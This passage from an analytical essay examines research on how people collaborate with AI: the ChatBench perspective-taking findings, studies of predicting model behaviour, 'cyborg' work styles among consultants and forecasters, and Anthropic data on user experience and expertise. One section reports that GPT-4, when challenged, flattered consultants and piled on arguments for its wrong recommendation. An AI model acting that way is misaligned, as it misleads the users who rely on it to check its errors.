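Some of the gain survives this objection. The extended model uses the free-text scores to identify questions that both the person and the AI would probably get wrong alone. On these, people with the AI scored 4.6 points higher than they would have by deferring to whichever of the two was more likely to be right (95% interval 0.9 to 8.1). Chang and colleagues suggest how this can happen. They looked at conversations that ended in a correct answer to questions the chatbot alone got right less than 10% of the time. In nearly half of them, the chatbot supplied the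 correct answer, so the user's way of asking may have helped. Some of these cases will be luck, because the comparison includes only conversations that ended in a correct answer.

For contrast, Riedl and Weidmann applied their approach to an older experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which 1,621 people judged book and beer reviews or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. Some worked alone. The rest saw an AI's answer, its confidence and usually an explanation, but could not talk to it. When the AI was right, people who saw its advice scored 6 to 25 points higher than those working alone, depending on the task. When it was wrong, they scored 11 to 14 points lower, and they did worse on all 23 questions it got wrong. Riedl and Weidmann conclude that their method does not always find collaboration, and that back-and-forth conversation is what allows people to gain where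 the AI fails.

This comparison is uneven because Bansal's AI gave wrong advice on all 23 questions, whereas the chatbots could often give right advice on the questions counted as unsolvable. The nearest equivalent in ChatBench is Llama on moral reasoning, where its free-text answers were right only 49% of the time. People scored 79% on those questions working alone and 72% with Llama. The drop could be due to chance, but there is no sign that being able to talk to an unreliable model helped.

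In Bansal's data, people differed almost as much in how readily they deferred to the AI as in how well they judged, on two of the three tasks. Someone who defers a lot will look skilled with an AI that is right 87% of the time and unskilled with one that is right 40% of the time. Part of what Riedl and Weidmann measured as collaborative ability may therefore be deference that happened to help. The same habit would hurt an operator of a base model, who throws away most of what the model writes.

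But people didn't defer to the AI blindly. Riedl and Weidmann looked at questions that people had answered before opening the chat, and selected the cases where either the person's first answer or the AI's answer was right, but not both. They added the share of correct first answers that people kept to the share of correct AI answers that people adopted. Someone who chose without regard to which answer was right would score 1, because keeping more of their own answers means adopting fewer of the AI's. People scored 1.47, though the one-letter tests probably inflate this figure too, because a chatbot that failed such a test may have agreed with the person in the chat.

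Knowing when to defer to a model may depend on knowing how good one's own judgement is. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) analysed 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. The AI raised their average accuracy only from 90.1% to 90.6%. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely gained more, by about half a percentage point for each standard deviation in how closely the two matched. Caplin and colleagues, including Martin and Weidmann, had found the same pattern among ordinary people who judged from photographs whether someone was over 21.

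Martin's result is fragile, since it stops being statistically significant under another common measure of how well confidence matches accuracy. It still offers a different account of who works well with AI, in which people need an accurate view of themselves as well as of the machine. Chang and colleagues recorded people's confidence before each question, so researchers could test this account on the same data Riedl and Weidmann used.

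### Perspective-taking

Riedl and Weidmann's own explanation is perspective-taking, or working out what another party knows, believes or intends. Earlier research found that people who are good at this make better teammates, even when they are no better at solving problems alone. Riedl and Weidmann wanted to know whether the same is true when the teammate is a chatbot.

The study used another model, GPT-4.1, rather than a psychological test to score each person's messages to the chatbot from 0 to 5 for signs of perspective-taking. The scoring instructions gave credit for noticing what the chatbot didn't know, explaining one's own level ("I'm a beginner in physics"), clearing up a misunderstanding or asking whether an answer could be wrong. Typing keywords as if into a search engine or writing "answer this question" without including the question counted against a person. The instructions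 also gave credit for "hello" and "thanks", which may reflect good manners more than insight into a language model.

Other AI models gave similar scores, but human raters agreed much less with each other. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, a single person's rating had a reliability of only 0.13, while averages of about five ratings reached 0.83. GPT-4.1's scores agreed with those averages at 0.42. The scores therefore reflect something that people also see in the conversations, though one reader can't reliably identify it.

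Each extra point of perspective-taking went with a 0.40 increase in the log-odds of a correct answer when people worked alone (95% interval −0.16 to 0.99). When they worked with AI, the increase was 0.65 larger (0.02 to 1.26). Riedl and Weidmann take this to mean that perspective-taking predicts success with AI but not success alone. That conclusion is too strong, because 0.40 is not a small effect and the interval leaves room for a large one. The interval for the 0.65 difference also includes zero under some of the other statistical assumptions they tried.

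They repeated the analysis with narrower instructions that ignored politeness and counted only reasoning about what the AI knows or can do. The estimate per standard deviation was almost the same, at 0.61 with the original instructions and 0.57 with the narrower ones, so politeness evidently wasn't producing the result. The estimate per point rose from 0.65 to 1.53, but this doesn't indicate a stronger result, because people's scores varied much less under the narrower instructions, with a standard deviation of 0.37 instead of 0.94.

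Perspective-taking also leaves most of the ability unexplained. Its correlation with the part of collaborative ability unrelated to solo ability was 0.22. At face value, that accounts for about 5% of the differences between people. Noisy measurement probably lowered the correlation, but even one twice as large would account for less than a fifth.

Riedl and Weidmann then asked whether perspective-taking improved the chatbot's replies, which GPT-4.1 also rated. People who generally scored higher on perspective-taking got better replies, while solo ability made no difference. But they may also be better educated or more used to chatbots, and either could be the real cause.

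To deal with this, Riedl and Weidmann also compared people with themselves. Suppose Ana usually scores 1 for perspective-taking but scores 3 on her seventh question, and the chatbot's reply to that question is unusually good. Her education can't be the reason, because it didn't change between her sixth and seventh questions. Across 5,868 conversations, replies tended to be better when people scored above their own average. This association was about a third as strong as the one found by comparing different people (0.09 compared with 0.27).

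Stable differences between people can't explain such a shift within one person, but Ana's high score comes from the same message the chatbot replies to. A full and clear message will get a better reply whether or not its writer thought about what the chatbot knew, and Ana may have understood the seventh question better than the others. The comparison between people avoids this problem because Riedl and Weidmann scored each person using only their messages on other questions, but stable differences between people could then be the cause. Riedl and Weidmann accept that they can't show that perspective-taking causes better results.

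Simply relaying the question accurately and in full may have mattered more. The strongest predictor of a poor reply was how far the person's message departed from the wording of the original question. Chang and colleagues looked at questions that GPT-4o always answered correctly alone but that people using it got wrong. GPT-4o had given the correct answer in only 36% of those conversations. In 69% of all those conversations, the person's first message was not a close restatement of the question, and people often left out information that GPT-4o needed.

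Perspective-taking still predicted better replies after Riedl and Weidmann controlled for message length and the change in wording. But a good part of working well with AI in this experiment was having the patience to give the AI the whole question, and copying and pasting would have made that patience unnecessary.

Riedl and Weidmann suggest that developers could train models to respond better to what their users know and think. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of improving a model's own perspective-taking, with simulated users. None produced a significant overall gain on ChatBench questions, coding or document editing. This shows that deliberately adding a social skill that seems useful need not improve results, though it doesn't directly address whether perspective-taking helps the human.

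### How well people predict a model

Kees and janus included prediction in their definition of a cyborg, but ChatBench participants didn't have to predict what the chatbot would do. Other researchers have tested this ability directly and found that most people are bad at it.

For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected almost 19,000 predictions. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. For example, after seeing that a model had correctly tracked the positions of players in a football match, people became more confident that it would answer a nearly identical question correctly, but it got that question wrong.

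Vafa and colleagues used these predictions to estimate how well eight models would perform if people used each one wherever they expected it to succeed. GPT-4 ranked first when people needed to be only 50% confident before using a model, but last when they needed to be 99% confident, although the scores at that threshold were very close. When a model answers many hard questions well, people may expect it to answer others that it can't.

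According to *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people who see how another person does on one task can predict well how that person will do on another, but they do badly at the same prediction for a language model. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Dreyfuss and Raux, in which people assumed that whatever is hard for humans must be hard for a model. A person with excellent social judgement might therefore be confidently wrong about where a model will fail.

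People seem to keep misjudging what an AI can do even after a little experience with it. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI's different abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they weren't, and never fully learned its particular strengths and weaknesses. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports a similar result from controlled simulations, in which users formed one overall opinion of an AI and carried it from task to task.

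After working with a model, people can also rate it more by what they were told about it than by how it performed. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found this among 162 people who used a GPT or Claude model that the researchers had presented as better than it was, worse than it was, or accurately. Testing an operator's predictions about a model is therefore a better way to judge their intuitions than asking their opinion of it.

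There is some reason to think people could learn this skill. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026), participants whose idea of an algorithm fully matched its real objective predicted its behaviour with 97.5% accuracy. But while 61% of people came close to the right idea when the algorithm was easy to think of and describe, fewer than 1% did otherwise. A language model has no single simple objective to guess, so users may need many hours to form a usable picture of it.

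### Social skill or deep intuition?

The trait that Riedl and Weidmann measured looks more like ordinary social skill than like the deep intuition that Kees and janus described in 2023. Many people explain problems to colleagues, say what they already understand and check doubtful answers every day at work, and nobody in ChatBench needed training or hundreds of hours of practice to do the same with a chatbot.

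Saßmannshausen and Wagener (2026), in *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI*, distinguish theory of mind, which concerns someone else's mental states, from a mental model, which concerns how a system works. They argue that people go wrong when they treat a language model like a human coworker. People did better on ChatBench when they told the chatbot what it needed, and the habits of a good coworker help with that. But the same habits can mislead people when they try to predict where a model will fail, as participants in the prediction studies had to do.

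The difference is even greater with a base model. Telling a tuned model "I'm a beginner in physics" will probably get a simpler explanation. A base model might treat the same words as the start of a forum post and continue it with a beginner's mistakes. The operator has to think about what kind of document would contain those words and how it would usually continue. Imagining the document's author may well draw on social skill, but the operator also needs to know how the model continues text, which ChatBench did not test.

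Repeating the experiment with a current model would probably tell us less. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which comes from a team developing a commercial test of AI use, explains the problem using the "AI floor", the score the AI would get by itself. Suppose the AI gets a share c of the questions right, anyone can copy those answers, and a person has a chance p of solving each of the rest. That person's expected score is c + (1 − c) × p. If c is 0.39, raising p from 0.2 to 0.6 raises the score from 51% to 76%. If c is 0.87, it raises the score only from 90% to 95%, so telling a good collaborator from a poor one takes many more questions.

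Making the questions harder may not help for long, because current models can handle many of the usual kinds of difficulty without help. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends testing what the person still has to contribute, such as noticing information that arrives late, knowing whose decision something is, and understanding the work they hand over. These are sensible things to test in an office worker, but they are very different from choosing among ten continuations of a paragraph.

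The evidence that collaborative ability is a separate trait comes mainly from ChatBench, though Ming's small forecasting study also links success with AI to personal traits. ChatBench participants did not use base models or branching tools, and their tasks lasted no more than a few minutes. A better test for cyborg-style work would give the same people three tasks: explaining a problem to another person, solving problems with a chatbot, and predicting what a base model will write. If experienced operators stood out only on the last task, their skill would be mostly knowledge of the model. If people with good social skills did as well as those operators on the last task without any practice, the ability would be less rare than the 2023 essay suggests.

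## How many people work this way without being taught?

Nobody has counted how many people can steer a model the way janus does without being taught. The closest evidence comes from studies of consultants and forecasters, which classed 60% and 21% of their participants, respectively, as "cyborgs", using looser definitions than Kees and janus do. The forecaster figure is more relevant to whether cyborg-style work can spread, because it counts a style associated with success, but it represents only nine people.

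### The consultants

Walsh describes a study by Candelon and colleagues in which 244 consultants from the Boston Consulting Group had to recommend which of a fictional company's three brands to invest in and write a memo to its chief executive. They had interview notes and business data, and could use GPT-4 as much as they wanted. The researchers recorded nearly 5,000 interactions with the model, about 20 per person, and interviewed the consultants afterwards.

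Candelon and colleagues sorted the consultants by who decided what needed doing and who decided how to do it:

- Cyborgs (60%) decided what to do but left much of the how to the AI, for example by giving it a persona, splitting the problem into parts or pointing out contradictions in its answers.
- Centaurs (14%) decided both. They asked the AI for background on an industry, for a method, or for better wording of something they had written.
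- Self-automators (27%) left both to the AI. Many pasted all the data into a single prompt, and 44% of them accepted the output without changing anything, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard.

No consultant let the AI choose what to do and then worked out how to do it alone.

A consultant could be a cyborg in this sense and still do bad work. Graders checked whether each consultant had picked the right brand and rated how persuasive the memo was. Centaurs picked the right brand most often. Cyborgs and centaurs wrote about equally persuasive memos, and self-automators wrote less persuasive ones. The consultants chose their own style, so the centaurs may have been better analysts to begin with.

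Some of the cyborgs went wrong because they asked GPT-4 to check its own answer and believed its confident defence of a mistake. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a companion study of 72 consultants who tried to validate the model's output. When a consultant questioned its recommendation, the model produced more statistics to support it. If the consultant persisted, the model apologised and flattered them but kept the same conclusion, then gave a wider range of arguments. Cyborgs who looked for errors by questioning the model could therefore end up with more reasons to believe them, while centaurs who had done the calculation separately could compare the model's answer with their own.

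The education writer Stephen Downes objects that the consultants used the 2023 version of GPT-4, and doubts that the business case had a correct answer. His first point is fair, since a current model may respond quite differently to a challenge. His second is less convincing, because in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, the trial these consultants apparently came from, 84% of people without AI reached the intended answer, compared with about 65% of those with it.

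The companion study also suggests that people could count as cyborgs without ever trying to validate an answer. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) links the study's findings to the same 244 consultants, of whom about 146 were cyborgs. If the 72 consultants who tried to validate an answer were the only ones who did, at least half of the cyborgs never tried.

There is also reason to doubt that 60% of untaught people in general would work this way, because some of the consultants may have been taught. Candelon and colleagues say the consultants did not receive different instructions about working with AI. But the trial's two groups with GPT-4 had 125 and 119 members, 244 in total, and the larger group had received videos and documents about prompting. If these are the same consultants Candelon and colleagues describe, about half of them had some teaching.

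They were also diligent people who knew researchers were watching. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, told Walsh that self-automation is much more common in many organisations, where people paste information into a chatbot and lightly edit what comes back. If so, the combined share of cyborgs and centaurs would be lower in an ordinary office than in this study.

A person's style may also change with the task. Someone might argue with a model for an hour over an investment and then let it write a routine email without checking the result. On EdTech's *Interesting Reads This Week* (2026) treats the three styles as useful archetypes, not rigid categories, and warns that the sample is narrow. One task can show how often people chose a style that day, but not how many people can use it well.

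### The forecasters

Ming's forecasting study connects the word "cyborg" more closely with good results. Ming explains in UC San Diego's *What Skills Do Humans Need to Become Robot Proof* that small groups of students at the University of California, Berkeley, had an hour to make ten predictions, including the price of oil in six months. The questions were still open on Polymarket, where people bet on future events, so neither the students nor the models could have memorised the answers. Ming analysed 77 people, 42 of whom had AI.

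Ming measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a forecast and what happened, averaged over all the questions. On the scale used here, the score for one question is 100 × (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 4 if the event happens and 64 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 25.

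Forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by giving the probability they actually believe. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% will score 9 if it happens and 49 if it doesn't, for an average of 21. A forecast of 95% will score almost nothing if it happens but about 90 if it doesn't, for an average of about 27. Exaggerated confidence therefore makes the average score worse even when the forecaster has picked the more likely outcome.

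The right-hand column of this table shows each score as a constant level of confidence. For example, a forecaster who always assigned a 62% probability to the outcome that occurred would score about the same as the people working alone.

| | Brier score | Equivalent probability given to what happened |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 3.5 | 81% |
| Cyborgs | 3.8 | 81% |
| Models alone | 5.5 | 77% |
| Automators | 10.4 | 68% |
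| People alone | 14.7 | 62% |
| Always answering 50% | 25 | 50% |
| Validators | 31.7 | 44% |

Automators asked the model for an answer and submitted it. Validators gave the model their own prediction and asked for evidence to support it. According to Ming's *Wall Street Journal* article, quoted in Slashdot's *Is AI Cannibalizing Human Intelligence?*, cyborgs argued with the model. They questioned it when it sounded confident and asked it for a counterargument when they felt sure themselves.

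The validators would have scored better by answering 50% to everything, and people without any AI had less than half their score (lower is better). One possible reason is that the supporting evidence made the validators more confident without making them more accurate. Suppose a validator starts out 60% sure of each of ten predictions, and half of them turn out to be right. The average score is 26. If the evidence raises the validator's confidence to 90% on all ten, the average rises to 41. Another possible reason is that weaker forecasters were more likely to use the model this way.

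The automators' score is harder to explain. Ming describes them as deferring to the model and matching its performance, but they scored 10.4 and the models alone scored 5.5. They may have used weaker models, asked worse questions or changed some of the answers. The cyborgs' score of 3.8 looks better next to the automators' score than next to the models' score, but the comparison with the models is a better test of whether the human contributed something.

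Ming also measured electrical activity in some participants' brains. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI's cyborg problem* that one kind of activity associated with mental effort fell by roughly 40% when students handed a question to the AI and submitted its answer. In the UC San Diego interview, Ming says that only "a couple of them" wore the equipment. The finding fits the description of automators as people who had stopped thinking about the question, but a couple of students are too few to show how common that was.

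### What nine people can show

The cyborgs did slightly worse than the market, at 3.8 against 3.5. Ming writes that they outperformed it on certain questions, but any two forecasters who disagree will each do better on some. Coming close to the market is still impressive for students with an hour and no special knowledge of the subject.

Forecasters can also be more accurate than the market. Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket’s “Most Accurate” Claim* reports that the company's professional forecasters did better than Polymarket on questions about central banks. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in that result, but it compared forecasts on the same questions.

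Many of Ming's questions may have had a clear favourite. A forecaster who knows that an event has probability q will score 100 × q × (1 − q) on average, and so would expect a score of 3.5 if every question had a favourite with about a 96% chance of being right. The market may have been lucky instead, but if it wasn't, a student could have come close to its score by finding the obvious answer and being suitably confident.

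The cyborgs' lead over the models alone is only 1.7 points. If nine people made ten forecasts each, their score is an average over 90 forecasts. A forecast of 90% scores 1 if it is right and 81 if it is wrong, so each one that went wrong instead of right would have added 0.9 points to the average, and two would have erased the lead.

The forecasters were also in teams of three, but Ming analysed them as individuals. Teammates hear the same arguments and may submit similar forecasts, so the nine cyborgs may not be nine independent pieces of evidence. If three teammates had all made the same confident mistake about one event, it would have added 2.7 points and put the cyborgs behind the models.

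The same problem affects the estimate of how common cyborgs are. Nine of the 42 people, or 21%, were cyborgs. If all 42 were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 12% to 36%. If teammates always shared a style, there would be only 14 independent cases, and the interval would run from about 8% to 48%. The right width is probably somewhere between these two, because teammates influence each other but don't always work alike.

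Ming assigned the styles afterwards, which is reasonable in a pilot but risks circularity. Someone who knows that a forecast turned out well may see productive disagreement in the conversation that led to it, and stubbornness in a similar conversation that led to a bad forecast. If 42 forecasters were equally skilled, the best nine would still score about 1.3 standard deviations better than average by luck. So if the labels partly depended on the scores, cyborgs would look skilled even if they weren't. Ming is preparing a replication with the analysis planned in advance, which could avoid this problem if people who haven't seen the scores assign the styles.

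### What set the cyborgs apart

Ming found that the cyborgs scored higher on perspective-taking, curiosity and intellectual humility (the willingness to accept that one may be wrong). Riedl and Weidmann also linked perspective-taking to success with a chatbot. The agreement between two studies with different tasks is encouraging, though neither can show that perspective-taking causes better results.

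Ming concludes that these traits mattered and raw cognitive ability didn't, but the claim about ability is doubtful. With nine cyborgs and 33 others, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their averages is about three-quarters of a standard deviation, so the cyborgs could have been considerably more intelligent without the study detecting it. Berkeley also selects its students for academic ability, so they probably vary less in it than the general population, which makes any effect harder to detect.

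The accounts of the study also disagree about which traits predicted who became a cyborg. Lichtenberg lists four, including fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems. If intelligence does matter, cyborgs may be much less common outside a selective university.

Small samples also exaggerate the differences they detect. With only nine cyborgs, a trait has to differ by a lot to be statistically significant, so the significant traits will tend to be ones whose differences were enlarged by chance. The three traits are worth testing in a larger study, but it would be premature to select or hire people based on them.

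### Is it 21%, or 5 to 10%?

Press accounts of what seems to be the same experiment give lower figures, and they differ on what the figures measure. Ming's newspaper article says the pattern emerged in roughly 5% to 10% of teams. The UC San Diego interview gives the figure as about 10% of the Berkeley students. Lichtenberg reports Ming's estimate as 5% to 10% of the general population, and the headline turns this into a claim that 90% of people can't or don't want to work this way.

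Some of these figures may be the same result with different denominators. Nine people are 21% of the 42 who had AI but 12% of all 77 in the analysis, which is close to "about 10%" of the students. This may be a coincidence. People without AI also shouldn't count in the denominator, because they had no chance to become cyborgs. The figure for teams is harder to reconcile with the preprint. If the 42 people made up 14 teams, 5% to 10% of the teams would be one team, or three people rather than nine.

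The preprint's 21% is the better figure for this experiment because it comes with a sample size and a named group. There is much less evidence for the estimate for the general population. Berkeley students are younger and more academically selected than most people, and no participants represented the rest of the population. The share also seems to depend on the software, since Ming found more cyborgs in a separate group whose model withheld answers.

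People's own reports would not be enough to establish how many work this way. Lichtenberg, an editor at *Fortune* who uses AI to write first drafts, told Ming that the description of a cyborg sounded familiar. It probably sounds familiar to many people, because few of us think we accept whatever a machine writes. Even a validator might sincerely say they had challenged the model for an hour.

### How 60% and 21% can both be right

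Ming's condition for a cyborg is that the person and the model correct each other. This is much harder to meet than the continuous conversation that Candelon and colleagues looked for. A consultant who spent an hour asking GPT-4 for more arguments in favour of the wrong brand could count as a cyborg in Candelon's study, but would look more like a validator in Ming's.

If 60% of people talk to a model continuously and about a third of those do it in a way that corrects errors, 21% of all people do both. This arithmetic only shows that the figures are compatible. The figures come from different people doing different work, so the true proportion of good collaborators among the consultants could be well above or below a third.

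The tasks also gave people different opportunities. A consultant analysing three brands and writing a memo could consult the model at many points. A group making ten predictions in an hour had six minutes for each, so handing over the question was more tempting. Ming also had no category for centaurs, so a student who asked the model for last year's oil prices and then forecast independently would have had to go into one of the other categories.

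The 60% is useful mainly as evidence that people are willing to work cyborg-style. More than half of these well-paid professionals, given a hard problem, chose to go back and forth with a model when they could have pasted in the question and accepted the answer. Getting such people to converse with a model seems less difficult than getting them to do it well.

### What a proper count would need

For a better estimate, researchers would define who counts before they see any results. Their choice of threshold can affect the estimate more than anything else. If ability follows a bell curve, about 16% of people are more than one standard deviation above average, but only about 2% are more than two above it. One sensible definition would include people who reliably do better with the model than either they or the model does alone. Ming's cyborgs met this standard as a group, but we can't tell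 from a group average how many of the nine met it individually.

To count potential operators, researchers would have to give people a base model and a branching tool such as Loom, and test how well they predict the model and judge its continuations. Someone who has never seen Loom can't do much with it at first, so every participant would need a short introduction to the controls. The introduction would have to leave out advice on steering the model, or the study would no longer measure what people can do without being taught.

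Researchers should draw a random sample from a stated population, such as office workers in one country. A call for volunteers would probably attract too many enthusiasts. They should also record how long each person has used language models, because "untaught" can describe both a beginner and someone who has practised alone for 500 hours. If they counted the two together, they would learn little about how common the ability is before practice.

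People would need to take the test more than once, because even a fairly good test overcounts a rare skill. Suppose 5% of people have the skill, and 80% of them pass a single session, but so do 10% of everyone else. Then 13.5% of people will pass, and about 70% of those who pass won't have the skill. If researchers count only people who pass two sessions, and the errors in the two are independent, about 4% of people will qualify, and fewer than a quarter of them will lack the skill. Using different tasks in the two sessions would also show whether the ability carries over from one kind of work to another.

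The sample would have to be much larger than Ming's. To estimate a share of around 10% to within three percentage points, researchers would need about 385 independent people. If participants worked in teams of three and their results correlated at 0.5 within a team, the study would need about 770 people, so testing them individually would require half as many participants.

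## Do experienced users succeed because they know the model or the subject?

Experienced users get better results from AI than beginners do, and so far there is more evidence that this comes from knowing the subject than from knowing the model. That evidence is mostly about chatbots and agents, though, and someone working with a base model probably needs to know both the subject and the model.

### Do people improve with practice?

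Practice is the obvious explanation for an operator like janus, who had hundreds of hours of it. In *Learning curves*, a report from March, Anthropic (2026) looked for signs of it among users of its own model, Claude. The data came from a million conversations on Claude.ai, the chat version, during one week in February. Anthropic compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else, in three steps:

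- With no adjustment, long-standing users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed.
- Among conversations about the same narrow task, such as valuing a particular company, the difference was about 3 points. Some of the advantage therefore came from bringing Claude tasks that tend to go well.
- After further adjustment for the model, the country and whether the conversation was for work, study or personal use, the difference was about 4 points.

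Long-standing users also went back and forth with Claude more and were much less likely to hand over a task with a single instruction. Anthropic had guessed a year earlier that experienced users would automate more. The result looks encouraging for cyborg-style work, but users' choice of product may explain part of it. In a later report that includes usage from May and June 2026, Anthropic found that the typical chat conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds, while the typical session in Claude Code, its coding agent, took one prompt. If long-standing users had switched to Claude Code for the tasks they delegate, their remaining chats would make them look more collaborative than they are.

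The 4-point difference may not come from learning at all, because people who signed up early differ from those who signed up late. Long-standing users were especially common among people doing AI research or raising money for a startup, while newer users were especially common among those asking for haikus and sports scores. Comparing people within a task only partly corrects for this, because a financial analyst and a student can both ask for the same valuation. Anthropic's later report describes early adopters as highly technical and says recent users bring tasks from lower-paid work. It does not update the comparison of success rates, and it uses time since sign-up only as a rough measure of enthusiasm when analysing what people expect from their jobs.

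Dissatisfied users also leave, which can produce the same gap even if nobody improves. Suppose half of all new users succeed in 75% of their conversations and the other half in 55%, for an average of 65%. If 80% of the first group and 35% of the second are still using Claude six months later, the remaining users will average about 69%.

Anthropic also had Claude judge whether each conversation had succeeded, using a method it had introduced in January. These judgements are based only on the transcript, so they miss any mistakes that users found later. Long-standing users may state their goals more clearly, which makes success easier to recognise. They may also be quicker to complain about a bad answer, which would make them look less successful. We don't know which effect is larger.

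To show that users learn, Anthropic would have to follow the same people from the month they signed up, count those who left, and compare the group each month with new users of the same models. Anthropic expects to separate learning from these other explanations better as it collects more data.

### What expertise looks like in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines knowledge of the subject instead. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. After each instruction, Claude reads files, edits code and runs commands, then reports back. People gave about four instructions in a typical session. They made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but 20% of those about how to do it. This way of working is much closer to delegation than to cyborg-style work.

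Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It based the rating on how precisely the user framed their directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user. The rating applies to the task, not the person's job, so an experienced programmer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language would count as a beginner. An accountant who had never written code could count as an expert by telling Claude exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and catching the case the script gets wrong.

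Anthropic counted a success as verified if Claude judged that the user had achieved their goal and the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved code that matched the request, or the user's explicit confirmation. It counted a session as troubled if the transcript showed clear evidence of errors, repeated attempts or frustration, and a troubled session as abandoned if it failed and Claude had written no code.

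| | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Abandoned after trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |
| Claude's actions per prompt | 5 | 12 (experts) |
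| Words Claude wrote per prompt | 600 | 3,200 (experts) |

The success rates allow for differences in the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the user worked in software. Most of the improvement is between novice and intermediate users, so a working knowledge of the subject seems nearly as useful as mastery.

Experts got more than five times as many words from Claude per prompt as novices did, but they also did different kinds of work. After adjustment for this and for the type of model, each step up the scale went with 9% more actions and 13% more words per prompt, or only about 41% more actions and 63% more words over the four steps from novice to expert. More output is also not a benefit in itself, since someone has to check it.

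Troubled sessions are hard to compare because experts and novices run into different kinds of problems. The estimated value of a troubled session roughly doubled from the bottom to the top of the expertise scale, which suggests that experts got stuck on harder problems. Anthropic thinks this may explain part of the difference in recovery rates. But if sessions on harder problems are harder to rescue, the comparison may understate the advantage of expertise.

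A background in software mattered less than the expertise rating. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Counting partial success, the figures were 89% and 88%. The ten largest occupational groups were all within seven points of the software group, and managers did slightly better than software workers.

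### Does the rating measure knowledge of the subject?

Anthropic concludes that success depends on how well people understand the problem they want to solve. But the three signs of expertise are also signs of skill with the model. A person who knows little about accounting but a lot about Claude might ask it to list the unusual cases, test each one and explain any odd results. That person would be framing the task precisely and asking for sensible checks, so they might get a high rating, while an excellent accountant who simply typed "fix the reconciliation" might get a low one.

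The expertise rating also overlaps with the measure of success. Asking Claude to run tests can raise a user's rating, and passing tests count as hard evidence of success. Suppose novices and experts both achieve their goals in 60% of sessions, but there is hard evidence of this in only a quarter of the novices' successful sessions and half of the experts'. Their verified success rates would be 15% and 30%, about what Anthropic found. The overlap can't explain the whole gap, because novices also did worse on partial success, which doesn't require hard evidence. But Claude judged partial success from the same transcript it used to rate expertise, and a user is likely to look more competent in a session that went well.

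Occupation is a somewhat better guide because Anthropic inferred it from different clues, such as people's vocabulary and the files they worked with. The small gap between occupations suggests that people don't need training in programming to direct a coding agent. It is weaker evidence on whether they need to know their own subject, since a lawyer automating a contract check already knows what a contract should contain. The managers' results could even support the opposite view, that skill in directing others carries over to directing an agent. Anthropic mentions this possibility but also notes that managers may just be more likely to say when they have got what they wanted.

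Anthropic could better separate the two explanations by comparing sessions from the same person. A tax lawyer might write a script about tax in the morning and build a game for her children in the afternoon. Her skill with Claude is much the same in both sessions, so if the tasks are equally hard and she does much better in the morning, her knowledge of tax is the likely reason. The comparison would exclude many users, because the average is only 1.7 sessions per person, but 400,000 sessions should leave plenty.

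### Measuring knowledge before people start

Researchers can avoid some of this circularity by asking people about their knowledge before they use the AI. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) did this in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* with 20 professionals at a large technology company. Each used the same coding agent and had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company.

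The data did not record who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute measure. Without guidance, the agent tended to construct it from the same information it then used for the predictions. The resulting model appeared to be more than 90% accurate, but only because it was predicting a measure built from its own inputs.

The eight participants with more experience of data science understood their own work better, scoring 51% on questions about what they had built, compared with 22% for the twelve novices. Their analyses were valid somewhat more often (59% against 50%), but only two of the eight produced a complete working analysis with example results, compared with six of the novices.

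Expertise was not enough to avoid the trap. Of the 15 people who built a model, 11 fell into the trap without noticing, including four of the six experts. The only two participants who recognised the problem were experienced data scientists. Three of the eight experts could not answer any of the questions about their own work. One of them had given the task to three agents and run out of time before reviewing the result.

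How closely people supervised the agent seems to have mattered a great deal. More involvement went with better understanding (a correlation of 0.73) but less complete work (−0.59). Experts can't apply their expertise to agent work they don't look at, and neither knowledge of the subject nor knowledge of the model will make them look. But involvement wasn't enough on its own, since one designer spent the whole session asking good questions and ended with almost nothing built.

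Ma and colleagues present these as ideas to test, because the sample was small and people rated their own expertise. Their measure of expertise also counted how often people did data science with AI, so it partly reflects experience with AI as well as knowledge of the subject.

*Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025) studied 36 students in a data science class. Those with more technical experience used AI more strategically, but the short time limit may have removed their advantage in performance. A short time limit would probably also hurt the performance of an operator who reads and compares ten continuations.

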